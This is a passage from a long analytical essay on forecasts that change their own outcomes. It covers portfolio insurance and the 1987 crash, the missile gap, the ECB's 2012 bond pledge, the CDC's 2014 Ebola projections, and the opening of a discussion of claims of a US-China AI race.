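On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones industrial average fell 22.6%. The S&P 500 index fell about 20%, and futures on it (contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date) fell 29%, though they should have kept pace with the index. At a volatility of 20% a year, an index typically moves about 1.3% in a day, so the fall in the futures was about 23 times the usual daily movement. If prices followed the model's random walk, such a day would almost certainly never have occurred in the lifetime of the universe.

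Part of the blame fell on portfolio insurance, a service that used the reasoning behind Black-Scholes to protect pension funds and other large investors. A fund can protect itself against a fall in prices by buying put options, but portfolio insurers imitated the effect of a put by selling shares or index futures as prices fell. Suppose a fund wants to protect 100 shares, now worth $100 each, from falling below $90 over the coming year. With a volatility of 20% and no interest, the fund would use the formula to set its holding at 73 shares at first, 54 if the price soon drops to $90, and 31 if it drops to $80.

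One fund can do this without disturbing the market. If many do it at once, their sales push the price down, and at the lower price the formula requires them to sell more. The model assumes that buying and selling to offset risk does not change how the share price moves, and widespread use of the model made that assumption false. MacKenzie and Bamford treat the crash as their main example of counterperformativity through hedging.

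It is uncertain how much of the fall portfolio insurance caused. The presidential commission that investigated the crash put the insurers' sales of futures that Monday at about $4 billion, and the futures fell further than the index. But stock markets also fell steeply that month in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance. Portfolio insurance probably deepened the American crash, but it can't have been the only cause. Banks also refused credit to securities firms for fear that the firms would fail, which made failure more likely, until Federal Reserve officials telephoned the banks and pressed them to keep lending. MacKenzie likens this to the run on the elder Merton's imaginary bank.

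After the crash, the line of implied volatilities was no longer flat. Options that pay out after a large fall have since cost more than the model implies, given the prices of other options on the same index. This "skew" contradicts the model, but that alone does not make it counterperformative. Healy, writing about other persistent anomalies in finance, distinguishes between those a model fails to explain and those its use has caused. The skew is counterperformative only to the extent that use of the model helped cause the crash that made traders fear another.

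In *On Performativity*, Brisset (2017) argues that the model never became self-fulfilling, and takes the crash as proof that the financial world had never fitted the model's underlying theory. This is convincing about share prices, because price sheets could not stop them from jumping. But traders could bring option prices into line with the formula for years while its assumptions about share prices remained wrong. MacKenzie claims only this, and describes the model's performativity as incomplete and limited to a particular period.

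### Gaming a model, and hoping it is wrong

Using a model can also make the world less like it through gaming, the second mechanism MacKenzie and Bamford describe. They illustrate it with the banking crisis of 2007–08. If a regulator or rating firm uses a model to decide which loans are safe, banks have an incentive to put together the riskiest loans that still pass. The loans then default more often than the model predicts, because the banks chose them to pass it.

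In the third mechanism, people adopt a model because they want it to be wrong. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot proposed models in which extreme price movements are far more common than the Black-Scholes model implies. Some people in finance adopted models of this family to make such movements less likely. This can work through a clearing house, which collects payments from traders who have lost money and passes them to those who have gained. On a normal day in the late 1980s, about $120 million changed hands this way at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the S&P futures traded. On the evening of the crash, buyers of those futures owed twenty times as much. The next morning, $400 million was still missing until a bank guaranteed it three minutes before trading was due to start. A clearing house that expects extreme price movements will demand larger deposits in advance. The next such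 movement then bankrupts fewer traders, and fewer of them have to sell in a hurry and drive prices down further.

A model used this way resembles a self-defeating forecast, and its later accuracy is a poor guide to its value. Calm markets might mean that the larger deposits worked or that the danger had been exaggerated.

### The four questions

Beliefs could change the outcome, within limits. MacKenzie imagines that an algebra mistake had led Black and Scholes to a formula that gave twice or half the correct value. Traders who relied on it would have kept losing money and soon dropped it. The management scholars Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss generalize this into an objection to claims of performativity, arguing that a false theory will fail no matter who believes it. Healy, too, insists that the formula was a genuine discovery and that traders adopted it because it worked.

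The objection is strong in a market, where mistakes soon show up as losses, but much weaker in the game between two states deciding whether to race. A state that races because of a baseless forecast sees its rival race as well, and never finds out that restraint would have turned out better.

*Was the forecast believed by those who could act?* According to *Performative Power in Science*, a representation's influence depends on how relevant it is to people, how many it reaches and whether they accept it. In Chicago, the sheets reached traders who could act on them, and those traders needed only to think that the sheets would make money. MacKenzie notes that once a firm has built a model into its routines, the model can have effects even if the staff are skeptical of it or don't know it is there.

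The evidence that traders acted because of the model is unusually good. They used the sheets of model prices to choose what to buy and sell, and sometimes read prices straight off them. At O'Connor and Associates, a Chicago trading firm, the morning meeting discussed whether to buy or sell "volatility", which traders could extract from prices only with a model. Much of this evidence comes from interviews held long afterwards, but MacKenzie conducted more than 60 and checked them against one another and against published records where possible.

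*Did this make it truer?* The answer differs between the general level of option prices and their pattern across strike prices. Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, compares modern option prices with those of the nineteenth century and finds that implied volatility dropped sharply, relative to how much shares actually moved, as soon as the Chicago exchange opened. That was too early for the sheets to have had much effect. Standard contracts and open competition among sellers are a more likely explanation, since buyers had previously found it hard to compare options.

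The pattern is better evidence for MacKenzie and Millo's account. Mixon finds a skew in both periods, so traders seem to produce one with or without a formula, and the flatter line before the crash seems to have been the exception. Spreading with the sheets would have flattened the line, but a long period without a crash might also have left traders less willing to pay for protection against one.

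## The missile gap and the security dilemma

American officials who forecast the size of the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s had very little to check their figures against, unlike options traders in Chicago, who could check their formula against market prices every day. Their forecasts were badly wrong for about four years. The officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by 1961, far more than the United States, and politicians called this expected lead the "missile gap". In the summer of 1961, the Soviet Union had four launchers. The United States built up its own missiles anyway, and the Soviet Union also built up its force later in the 1960s. The declassified record only partly supports the conclusion that the forecast started the race.

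### The forecasts

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The agencies then pushed those dates later, and in February 1960 they first estimated how many missiles would be ready on launchers. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares those figures with the real ones, which analysts worked out later.

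| | Actual launchers | Joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts assumed that one factory was making the missiles for the low figures and two for the high figures. Nobody had identified a deployment site, but the analysts reasoned that Soviet secrecy would hide such sites, so failing to find them proved little. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the agencies would rather have given no numbers because the evidence on deployment was so poor, but that the threat was too important for them to stay silent.

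One piece of evidence correctly suggested that the Soviet missile programme was moving more slowly than feared. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviet Union to have carried out 30 to 40 test flights by the summer of 1959, but it had carried out 25. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, though it still thought there could be 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. Meanwhile, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was announcing that mass production had begun, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper of June 1959.

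Several of the forecasters had something to gain. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest figures, and its intelligence chief argued that Moscow wanted decisive superiority. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, preferred the low end. In Congress, Democrats used the numbers against President Eisenhower, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions a similar pattern, in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerate foreign threats. But interests can't explain the whole error. The outside panel included people from missile companies, yet it slowed the expected pace. The Army and Navy's low figure for mid-1961 was still 35 times too high.

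### What the satellites found

The United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite in August 1960, and several successful missions followed in the summer of 1961. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, also supplied material on the ICBM programme's difficulties. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. They now thought Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model.

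When they had evidence, the agencies forecast well. They predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the true number was 91. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250. The agencies had also been roughly right all along about shorter-range missiles, for which the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers, mostly within reach of Western Europe.

### The American build-up

Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap. The next month Kennedy still asked Congress to raise the planned number of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and to double the capacity for producing Minuteman ICBMs. The September estimate did not reverse these plans. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 larger Titan IIs and 656 missiles on 41 submarines.

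McNamara said in a speech that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. This is good evidence that overestimates mattered, since he had made the decisions, though he was also defending them. Desmond Ball, in his 1980 history of the build-up, puts more weight on domestic politics. The Air Force wanted far more than 1,000 Minutemen, and McNamara reportedly told Kennedy that he was proposing the smallest number Congress would accept. By then the forecast had convinced Congress and the voters, so officials who no longer shared that belief still had to deal with it.

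Sputnik complicates this account because it alarmed forecasters and budget officials at the same time. The Defense Department approved Minuteman in early 1958, and work on Polaris had begun before Sputnik. Some build-up would therefore have happened without talk of a gap. The forecast probably made the build-up larger and harder to stop.

### Spirals and deterrence

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, gives the standard account of how such fears reinforce each other. It begins with the stag hunt. If one hunter says he doubts the others, they become more likely to think he will leave the hunt, and so more likely to leave themselves. This gives him more reason to leave.

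An analyst can hide the good outcome by leaving it out. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that recommended building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered what would happen if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but left out the case in which neither did.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises two explanations of how governments blunder into war, both from an earlier book by Jervis. In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival, expecting it to back down. The rival instead becomes frightened or angry, and more hostile. The first government then decides that it was too mild, and two states with minor differences end up close to war. Governments make this mistake because they underestimate how threatening they look. In 1949 the American secretary of state,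 Dean Acheson, told the Senate that any country objecting to the NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Jervis cites this as a failure to imagine that a state with no plans to attack might still be afraid.

In the deterrence model, making concessions is the mistake. The rival concludes that threats work, demands more, ignores later warnings and goes too far. The two models therefore give opposite advice. Concessions are more dangerous if the rival knows it is an aggressor, because it will take them for weakness. They are also more dangerous if its demands are illegitimate, or if they make it strong enough to take more.

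The missile gap has features of both models. American planners feared an attack on their bomber bases, and the weapons they bought to prevent one gave Moscow reason to fear an attack too. But Khrushchev's talk of missiles was partly meant to frighten Western governments into accepting his 1958 demand that their troops leave West Berlin.

### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two things. One is whether it is easier to attack or to defend. Suppose each state can offset a dollar of its rival's new military spending with 50 cents of its own. If one state adds $100 million, the other adds $50 million, the first answers with $25 million, and the replies keep shrinking until the combined increase levels off at $200 million. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.20, the replies go from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million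 and keep growing.

The same balance determines whether a state gains by striking first. Suppose two states have 100 single-warhead missiles each, and each missile has a 90% chance of destroying an enemy missile. A surprise attack with all 100 leaves the victim with about 10. If concrete silos reduce the chance to 30%, the victim keeps about 70 and the attacker has none.

The other variable is whether states can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. Fortresses can't be used to invade, so a state that builds only fortresses protects itself without threatening its neighbours. Together the two variables give four situations.

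| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous: states that want only safety arm and act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but states can manage it |
| Weapons differ | Aggression is possible, but other states get warning of it | Safest |

Jervis classed land-based ICBMs as both offensive and defensive, because the same missile can retaliate against a city or strike first at enemy missiles. In the late 1950s both sides' bombers and missiles were also easy to destroy on the ground, which put the two sides close to the most dangerous situation. Silos later reduced the danger, and submarines reduced it further, because missiles at sea were hard to find and were then too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. The submarine-launched Polaris was therefore a less threatening part of the American build-up than the land-based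 Minuteman.

What governments believe about these variables can matter as much as the facts. Before 1914, European governments thought the attacker would win quickly, so they prepared to attack early. Trenches and machine guns favoured the defender, and Jervis thinks governments that had understood this would have had no reason to strike first. He similarly argued that nuclear "superiority" helps a state in a crisis mainly if both sides think it does. Other countries took their views on this largely from the American debate, so analysts who warned that the United States would look weak with fewer missiles were helping to make it look weak.

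### What a rival can learn from an arms programme

In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser (1997) develops Jervis's argument by asking what states learn from each other's weapons. He treats the security dilemma as the rational basis of the spiral model, so states can end up competing without making any mistake. He distinguishes states that want only security from "greedy" states, which would expand even if they were safe. Each state has to guess which kind its rival is, using the rival's arms as evidence.

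For example, suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be greedy or to want only security. It also thinks 90% of security-seeking states would build only defensive weapons, but only 20% of greedy ones would. If the rival then builds only defensive weapons, the chance that it wants only security rises from 50% to about 82%. If the only useful weapon is an ICBM, which both kinds of state want, the government learns almost nothing from seeing one built. Restraint is convincing because a greedy state would have to give up weapons it wants for expansion, but it can also leave a peaceful state exposed.

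By this reasoning, the Soviet Union's having only four launchers should have reassured Washington. Moscow instead hid how few it had and boasted of having many. It had a reason to, since admitting to four would have shown the United States that a first strike might succeed.

Alexander Wendt gave beliefs a larger role in his 1992 article "Anarchy Is What States Make of It". He argued that anarchy, meaning the absence of a world government, doesn't by itself make states rivals. They learn to be rivals or friends from how they treat each other. His best-known illustration, from a later article, is that Americans worry more about five North Korean nuclear weapons than about 500 British ones. In the stag hunt, the players' preferences are fixed and only their expectations change. Wendt thought that dealings between states could also change what the states want, and so which game they are playing.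 He conceded that a single predatory state can force the others to arm, and that rivalry is hard to undo once established.

*The Role Of Self-Fulfilling And Self-Negating Prophecies In International Relations* (Houghton, 2009) applied this idea to scholars' own theories. Houghton argued that two theories are self-fulfilling, one that democracies do not fight each other and the other that trade prevents war. A president who believes the first will feel less threatened by another democracy's army and do less to alarm that country. Houghton considered the prediction of a "clash of civilizations" self-negating so far, but thought it could become self-fulfilling. His arguments need the same test as the missile gap. Democracies had mostly avoided fighting each other long before presidents cited the theory, so belief in it cannot explain the whole pattern.

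### Would Moscow have built up anyway?

In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that the United States was well ahead. A year later Khrushchev tried to station missiles in Cuba, and most historians think that narrowing the American lead was one of his motives. After he backed down, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that his country would never let this happen again. In 1963 Soviet leaders approved the UR-100, a small ICBM that, like Minuteman, was suited to mass production, and around 1970 the Soviet Union overtook the United States in ICBMs. This order of events is consistent with a Soviet reaction to the American build-up.

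The Soviet missile buildup also fits a plan that Moscow already had. According to the September 1961 estimate, urgent work on a second-generation ICBM began in about 1958, before Kennedy took office, and Soviet leaders had always wanted several hundred launchers. The large force aimed at Europe shows that they would build missiles in quantity once they had a design they liked. The leaders who replaced Khrushchev in 1964 were also more generous to the armed forces.

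In the 1970s, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter made the best-known case that the United States had not instigated the arms race, which *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) recounts. He used detailed data to show that after the missile gap, American officials usually predicted fewer Soviet missiles than Moscow went on to build. If each side had simply matched the other, the Soviet Union should have stopped when the United States levelled off at 1,054 ICBMs in 1967, but it kept going to about 1,500. In a Pentagon history finished in 1981, Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe also found that neither side built its forces only in direct response to the other.

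According to War on the Rocks, some of the Cold War research on this question began because analysts feared that belief in an action-reaction cycle had distorted American policy. Officials who think a rival only reacts will expect it to stop when they stop.

Wohlstetter's evidence is strong against the idea that American decisions drove the whole race, but weaker for the years from 1961 to 1963, when Moscow had just learned how far behind it was and was choosing how many of its new missiles to build. The American build-up probably made the Soviet one bigger and more urgent, though Moscow would probably have gone beyond a few dozen launchers anyway.

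### Errors in both directions

In the 1930s the more damaging mistake was to underestimate a rival's ambitions. Jervis explains that British leaders thought the First World War had been an avoidable spiral, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances who would settle for fair treatment. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but it "helped destroy Europe". In terms of the two-state game, Hitler preferred to race whatever Britain did, so British restraint could not have led Germany to hold back.

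Britain misjudged Hitler's aims more than his weapons. The historian Wesley Wark found that British intelligence first underestimated German rearmament and then, from about 1936, exaggerated it. Fear of German bombers became an argument for concessions. Overestimating a rival's strength can therefore lead to appeasement as well as to an arms race.

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that the United States has tended to err towards alarm. Besides the missile gap, they discuss the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but in June 1942 German leaders decided against an all-out effort because it would take too long to affect the war. Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to start, given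 what they knew, but think better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons and slowed the Soviet bomb, which relied on stolen American secrets. They advise collecting more intelligence and listening to dissenters, and they extend their warning to claims about Chinese AI.

They quote the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg as saying that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four ICBMs, but the declassified text gives 10 to 25 launchers. Their point still holds, because the United States already had about forty.

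Belfield and Ruhl chose their two examples because they were mistakes, so the examples can't show how often American forecasters overestimate. American forecasters have also underestimated Soviet progress. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test an atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one within weeks. Together with Wohlstetter's figures for the later 1960s, this suggests that American forecasters were often wrong about secret programmes, in both directions.

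### The four questions

Beliefs could change the size and timing of the missile competition, because each government armed partly out of fear of the other. Both would have been safer and richer with fewer missiles. But no belief in Washington was likely to stop the competition altogether, because Khrushchev wanted gains in Berlin as well as safety, and both countries had begun their missile programmes before the forecasts.

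Many people with the power to act on the forecast believed it, including leading senators and much of the Air Force. Eisenhower doubted it and resisted a crash programme. McNamara had stopped believing in the gap before he made his largest decisions, but he still needed money from a Congress that had spent three years hearing about it.

The United States expanded its missile force partly because of the forecast of a missile gap. McNamara's testimony supports this, and the political pressure for large numbers of missiles is hard to explain without the forecast. Sputnik and rivalry between the armed services also contributed to the buildup.

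The prediction that the Soviet Union would be far ahead in the early 1960s was self-defeating, if it had any effect, because the American response widened a lead that the United States already had. The broader expectation of an arms race was more plausibly self-fulfilling. The United States built more missiles than it needed because it feared a large Soviet force, and this buildup gave Moscow another reason to build such a force.

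## Two warnings that helped prevent the outcome: the euro in 2012 and Ebola in 2014

People sometimes publish a forecast hoping it will prove wrong. In 2012 the president of the European Central Bank (ECB) said that fear of a euro break-up was reinforcing itself, and promised to stop it. In 2014 American health officials published a figure of 1.4 million Ebola cases to show what could happen if nobody did more. Neither disaster occurred. There is good evidence that the ECB's announcement helped, but the evidence on the Ebola forecast is mixed.

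### How fear of leaving the euro raised the risk of leaving

In 2012, investors feared that Spain, Italy and other countries might give up the euro. A country that left would probably repay its debts in a new, weaker currency, so investors demanded higher interest. The higher interest made the debts harder to repay, which made leaving more likely.

As in a bank run, lenders can prove right whether they trust a government to keep the euro or fear that it will leave. Suppose they would accept 2% a year from a government that is certain to keep it. If they come to see a 10% chance that the government will leave within a year and repay them in money worth 40% less, they need about 6.25% to earn the same on average. If the government's debt equals a year's national income, the difference will eventually cost it more than 4% of that income every year, and it must raise taxes or cut spending to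 pay. If protests follow, lenders may raise their estimate to 20%, and then they need about 11%. If they had seen no risk at the start, the government would have gone on paying 2% and had little reason to leave.

### What Draghi said

Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, told investors in London on 26 July 2012 that the extra interest some governments paid had more and more to do with "convertibility", the risk that their bonds would end up in another currency (*Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*, Draghi, 2012). He argued that it was the ECB's job to deal with this extra interest where it stopped the bank's interest rate decisions from reaching the whole euro area. He promised that the bank would do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro" as far as its mandate allowed, and added, "believe me, it will be enough."

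Draghi announced no programme that day, but BBC News' *ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi* (2012) reported that the yield on Spain's ten-year bonds, which indicates what the country would pay to borrow, fell from a record 7.6% to 7%. Investors generally thought a government could not pay more than 7% for long.

The details followed on 6 September. In the *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)* (Draghi and Constâncio, 2012), Draghi said that large parts of the euro area were in a "bad equilibrium", where self-fulfilling expectations "feed upon themselves and generate very adverse scenarios". He also blamed the countries' own policy mistakes, and said a solution needed "both legs", ECB intervention and national reforms. Intervention would not work unless the ECB demanded reforms, but reforms were not producing results quickly because the fear persisted.

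### A promise to buy bonds

The ECB called its new programme Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). Under the ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012), it could buy government bonds with one to three years left to run. It would buy them from investors, because the European Union's treaty forbids it to buy directly from governments. A country qualified only if it had agreed to a reform programme with the euro area's rescue funds, and the ECB would stop buying if the country broke the programme's terms. The ECB would also withdraw as much money from the banking system as it spent on bonds.

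Two of the terms were directly relevant to the loop. First, the ECB set no limit in advance. If it had promised to spend, say, €200 billion, investors would have had a reason to sell before the money ran out. Second, it gave up any claim to be repaid before other lenders. Otherwise, each ECB purchase would have made the remaining bonds riskier for everyone else. Suppose a government owes 100 on its bonds and can repay only 60. If it owes 40 of that to the ECB and must repay the ECB first, the other investors receive 20 of the 60 they are owed, or about 33%. With equal treatment, they receive 36, or 60%.

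The ECB has never bought a bond under the programme. Investors no longer needed to rush to sell if they believed that the ECB would buy, much as insured depositors don't need to rush to withdraw their money.

### Did the announcement lower the yields?

Italy's ten-year yield was 6.6% in July 2012, according to the financial website Convex Trade. By the end of the year it had fallen to about 4.5%, and Spain's was a little above 5%. Better economic prospects do not explain this fall, because ECB staff lowered their growth forecasts for 2012 and 2013 between June and September. The economists Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji found that government debt kept rising relative to national income in the countries whose yields fell. Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza, who studied the question as economists at the ECB, looked at the days around the announcements and allowed for other economic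 news. They estimated that the announcements lowered Spanish and Italian two-year yields by about two percentage points and left German and French ones unchanged.

It is harder to say how much of the calm in later years came from the promise, because European leaders had also agreed in June 2012 to create a common bank supervisor, and Spain and Italy were cutting their deficits. Draghi cited both developments in London as reasons for confidence.

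The programme had critics from the start, including one member of the ECB's Governing Council, who voted against it. At the September press conference, a reporter raised a complaint from Germany's Free Democrats that the ECB would be illegally financing governments. The European Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2015. Another reporter asked why a third attempt at buying bonds should succeed when those of 2010 and 2011 apparently had not, and Draghi pointed mainly to the reform conditions. A third asked how the ECB could stay independent if it had to stop buying whenever a country broke its agreement. No country ever applied, so nobody found out whether the ECB would have stopped buying and risked restarting the panic.

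### The CDC's two futures for Ebola

By the end of August 2014, health authorities had counted 3,685 Ebola cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. In September, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, a forecast for Liberia and Sierra Leone by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues.

The calculation, done in a spreadsheet, depended mainly on the share of patients in isolation. The CDC assumed that a patient at home without isolation infected 0.3 people a day, a patient in a treatment unit 0.02, and a patient isolated elsewhere 0.03. Over six infectious days, the first patient infects 1.8 people and each of the other two infects fewer than 0.2. If 18% of patients are in isolation, as the CDC assumed for late August, the average patient infects about 1.5 others and the epidemic grows. At 70%, the average is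 about 0.65, and the epidemic shrinks roughly as fast as it grew at 18%.

Meltzer and his colleagues calculated that the two countries would have 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. They believed the true number was about 2.5 times the reported one, or 1.4 million. But if 70% of patients were in isolation by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by the same date. They also estimated that each month's delay in expanding treatment would roughly triple the peak number of daily cases. Governments had recently promised more aid, and they called their higher projections "very unlikely" if that aid arrived quickly.

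### The final count

The whole epidemic, including Guinea, had 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths, with about 21,000 of the cases occurring by mid-January 2015. The Salt Lake Tribune's *CDC's top disease modeler courts controversy* (2015) described the forecast as 65 times worse than what happened, but that compares an estimate including unreported cases with a count of reported cases only. For reported cases in the two countries, the forecast was about thirty times too high.

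Nearly all of that error came from Liberia. The CDC had projected 226,000 reported cases there by 27 December, but the actual number was 8,012, according to its *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015). It had projected 7,600 cases for Sierra Leone without further help, but the country had 9,409 even though help came.

### Did the forecast bring aid?

Thomas Frieden, then the CDC's director, and Inger Damon, a co-author of the forecast, wrote in *Ebola in West Africa* (2015) that the forecast was "key" to the speed and scale of the response. They had an obvious interest in thinking so, but outside researchers agree. In *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017) criticize the early models' accuracy but still consider the dire estimates "likely the catalyst" for a strong international response.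 Donors had given about $155 million by mid-September 2014. By March 2015 the total was about $2.2 billion, nearly half of it from the United States, according to Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*.

President Obama announced a major American commitment on 16 September, before the projections were published: a military operation, a training site for thousands of health workers, and treatment units with more than a thousand beds. Publication can't have caused that decision, but the projections themselves may have contributed to it. The CDC had asked Meltzer for them in early August, and its staff briefed Obama on the day of the speech. In *Remarks on the Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (Obama, 2014), he warned that "hundreds of thousands" could become infected. But people were also dying outside full hospitals by then, and that could have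 persuaded governments to act without any forecast.

Jeremy Konyndyk, who led the American aid agency USAID's response, still thinks the expansion was slow. In *Struggling with Scale* (Konyndyk, 2019), he notes that the United States sent a larger disaster team only several months after the spread accelerated, and military forces more than a month after that.

### Was the model wrong anyway?

Liberia's epidemic began to decline before most of the aid could have had an effect. New cases peaked at about 600 a week in mid-September, before the CDC published its forecast. Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients* reports that nine of the eleven units the American military built in Liberia never had an Ebola patient. In Lofa County, transmission had been falling since early August, according to *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes*. A local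 treatment centre was expanding at the time, and sick people became about twice as likely to seek care during the outbreak. KFF's *With Many U.S.-Built Ebola Treatment Units Empty, Health Officials Draw Lessons* reports that many officials later concluded that cheap measures by residents had helped more than the American treatment centres.

Chowell and colleagues explain that the early models overshot because the modellers assumed cases would keep multiplying at a constant rate. National totals did grow this way for a while, but they were the sum of many local outbreaks, each of which slowed after a few rounds of infection. Ebola spreads through close contact, with more than 70% of infections passing between relatives, so the virus soon ran short of new people to infect within a family. Frightened people also changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. District figures would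 have revealed the slowdown, but they became public only in November.

A forecast that already included more treatment beds was also far too high. *Ebola Cases and Health System Demand in Liberia*, a separate modelling study, projected about 130,000 cases in the country by the end of the year without more beds and about 50,000 with around 1,700 beds. Liberia reported roughly 8,000. Unreported cases could explain part of the gap, but hardly most of it.

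### Judging a warning that people heeded

A low case count could mean that the warning had worked or that it had exaggerated the danger. Aaron King, an epidemic researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks forecasts like the CDC's damage the credibility of public health. He told a reporter that people lose confidence "once we cry wolf" and the predictions fail. Meltzer replied that he was not sorry. He had given a worst case, and he thought officials needed a number they could use.

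For the scenario that did occur, in which action was urgent, Frieden and Damon report that the model projected 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by 21 January 2015, against an actual range of 8,500 to 24,000. Only the lower actual figure is a count, since the upper one allows for unreported cases. Frieden and Damon did not measure separately whether isolation had increased as the scenario assumed, but inferred it from the match. Another scenario in the original paper, with a slower increase in treatment, had a peak of 1,335 cases a day, while Liberia and Sierra Leone together never had more than about 200.

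The CDC also estimated that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented 9,097 Ebola cases in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. But *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* used the same model to estimate how many cases would have occurred without these measures. If the model exaggerated how fast Ebola would spread without them, it also exaggerated how many cases they prevented.

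Short forecasts are easier to judge, because people have less time to respond to them. The CDC's projections for about two weeks ahead were within 9% of the reported cases in both countries. The World Health Organization projected only as far as early November, when it expected 21,000 cases in the three countries. It had counted 13,567 by the end of October, according to *Models overestimate Ebola cases* (Butler, 2014). Meltzer and his colleagues had suggested that limiting projections to about three months might be wiser, but their projection of 1.4 million cases was for a date almost five months after their last data.

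### The four questions

| | The euro, 2012 | Ebola, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Could beliefs change the outcome? | Yes. Borrowing costs depended on what investors expected. | Only by changing what people did about the disease. |
| Was the forecast believed by those who could act? | Investors took the risk of exit seriously, and later believed Draghi. | American officials took it seriously, probably before publication. |
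| Did they act because of it? | Investors demanded more interest, and the ECB offered to buy bonds because of that fear. | Probably in part. Many Liberians had already acted because of the disease itself. |
| Did this make it truer? | Fear made exit likelier until July. The ECB's promise then made it less likely. | Probably less true, mainly in Sierra Leone, where cases peaked only in November. In Liberia the effect was small. |

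Draghi made his own forecast when he said the ECB's action would be enough. It came true largely because investors believed it, and they had reason to, since he led the only institution that could create euros without limit. An analyst with no money to commit might have frightened investors further by giving the same diagnosis.

The CDC could not order soldiers to Liberia or pay for hospitals, and a promise to fight a virus does not make it less infectious. The agency's forecast could help only if other people acted, so the scenario in which the epidemic ended was at least as useful as the estimate of 1.4 million cases. Frieden and Damon say the 70% target led to community isolation facilities and American contracts for burial teams, first in Liberia and later in Sierra Leone.

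## The claim that the United States and China are in an AI race

Most of the Americans who say that their country is in an AI race with China want the country to go faster. They make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that the two countries are competing over a valuable technology. The second is that both are racing to AGI or superintelligence, and that whichever gets there first will dominate the other permanently. The second claim could do more harm by coming true, because a government that believed only the first would have little reason to risk safety for a lead of a few months.

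### From China's 2017 plan to "Winning the Race"

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer, dates American fears of losing such a race to that plan. American companies soon began using this fear to their advantage. According to a New Yorker report cited in the article, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would make the country fall behind its Chinese competitors.

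The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the claim official standing in 2021. It warned that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition, and asked for more research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on the export of chip-making equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Some of the companies that had warned about Chinese competition benefited. Scale AI, whose chief executive told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.

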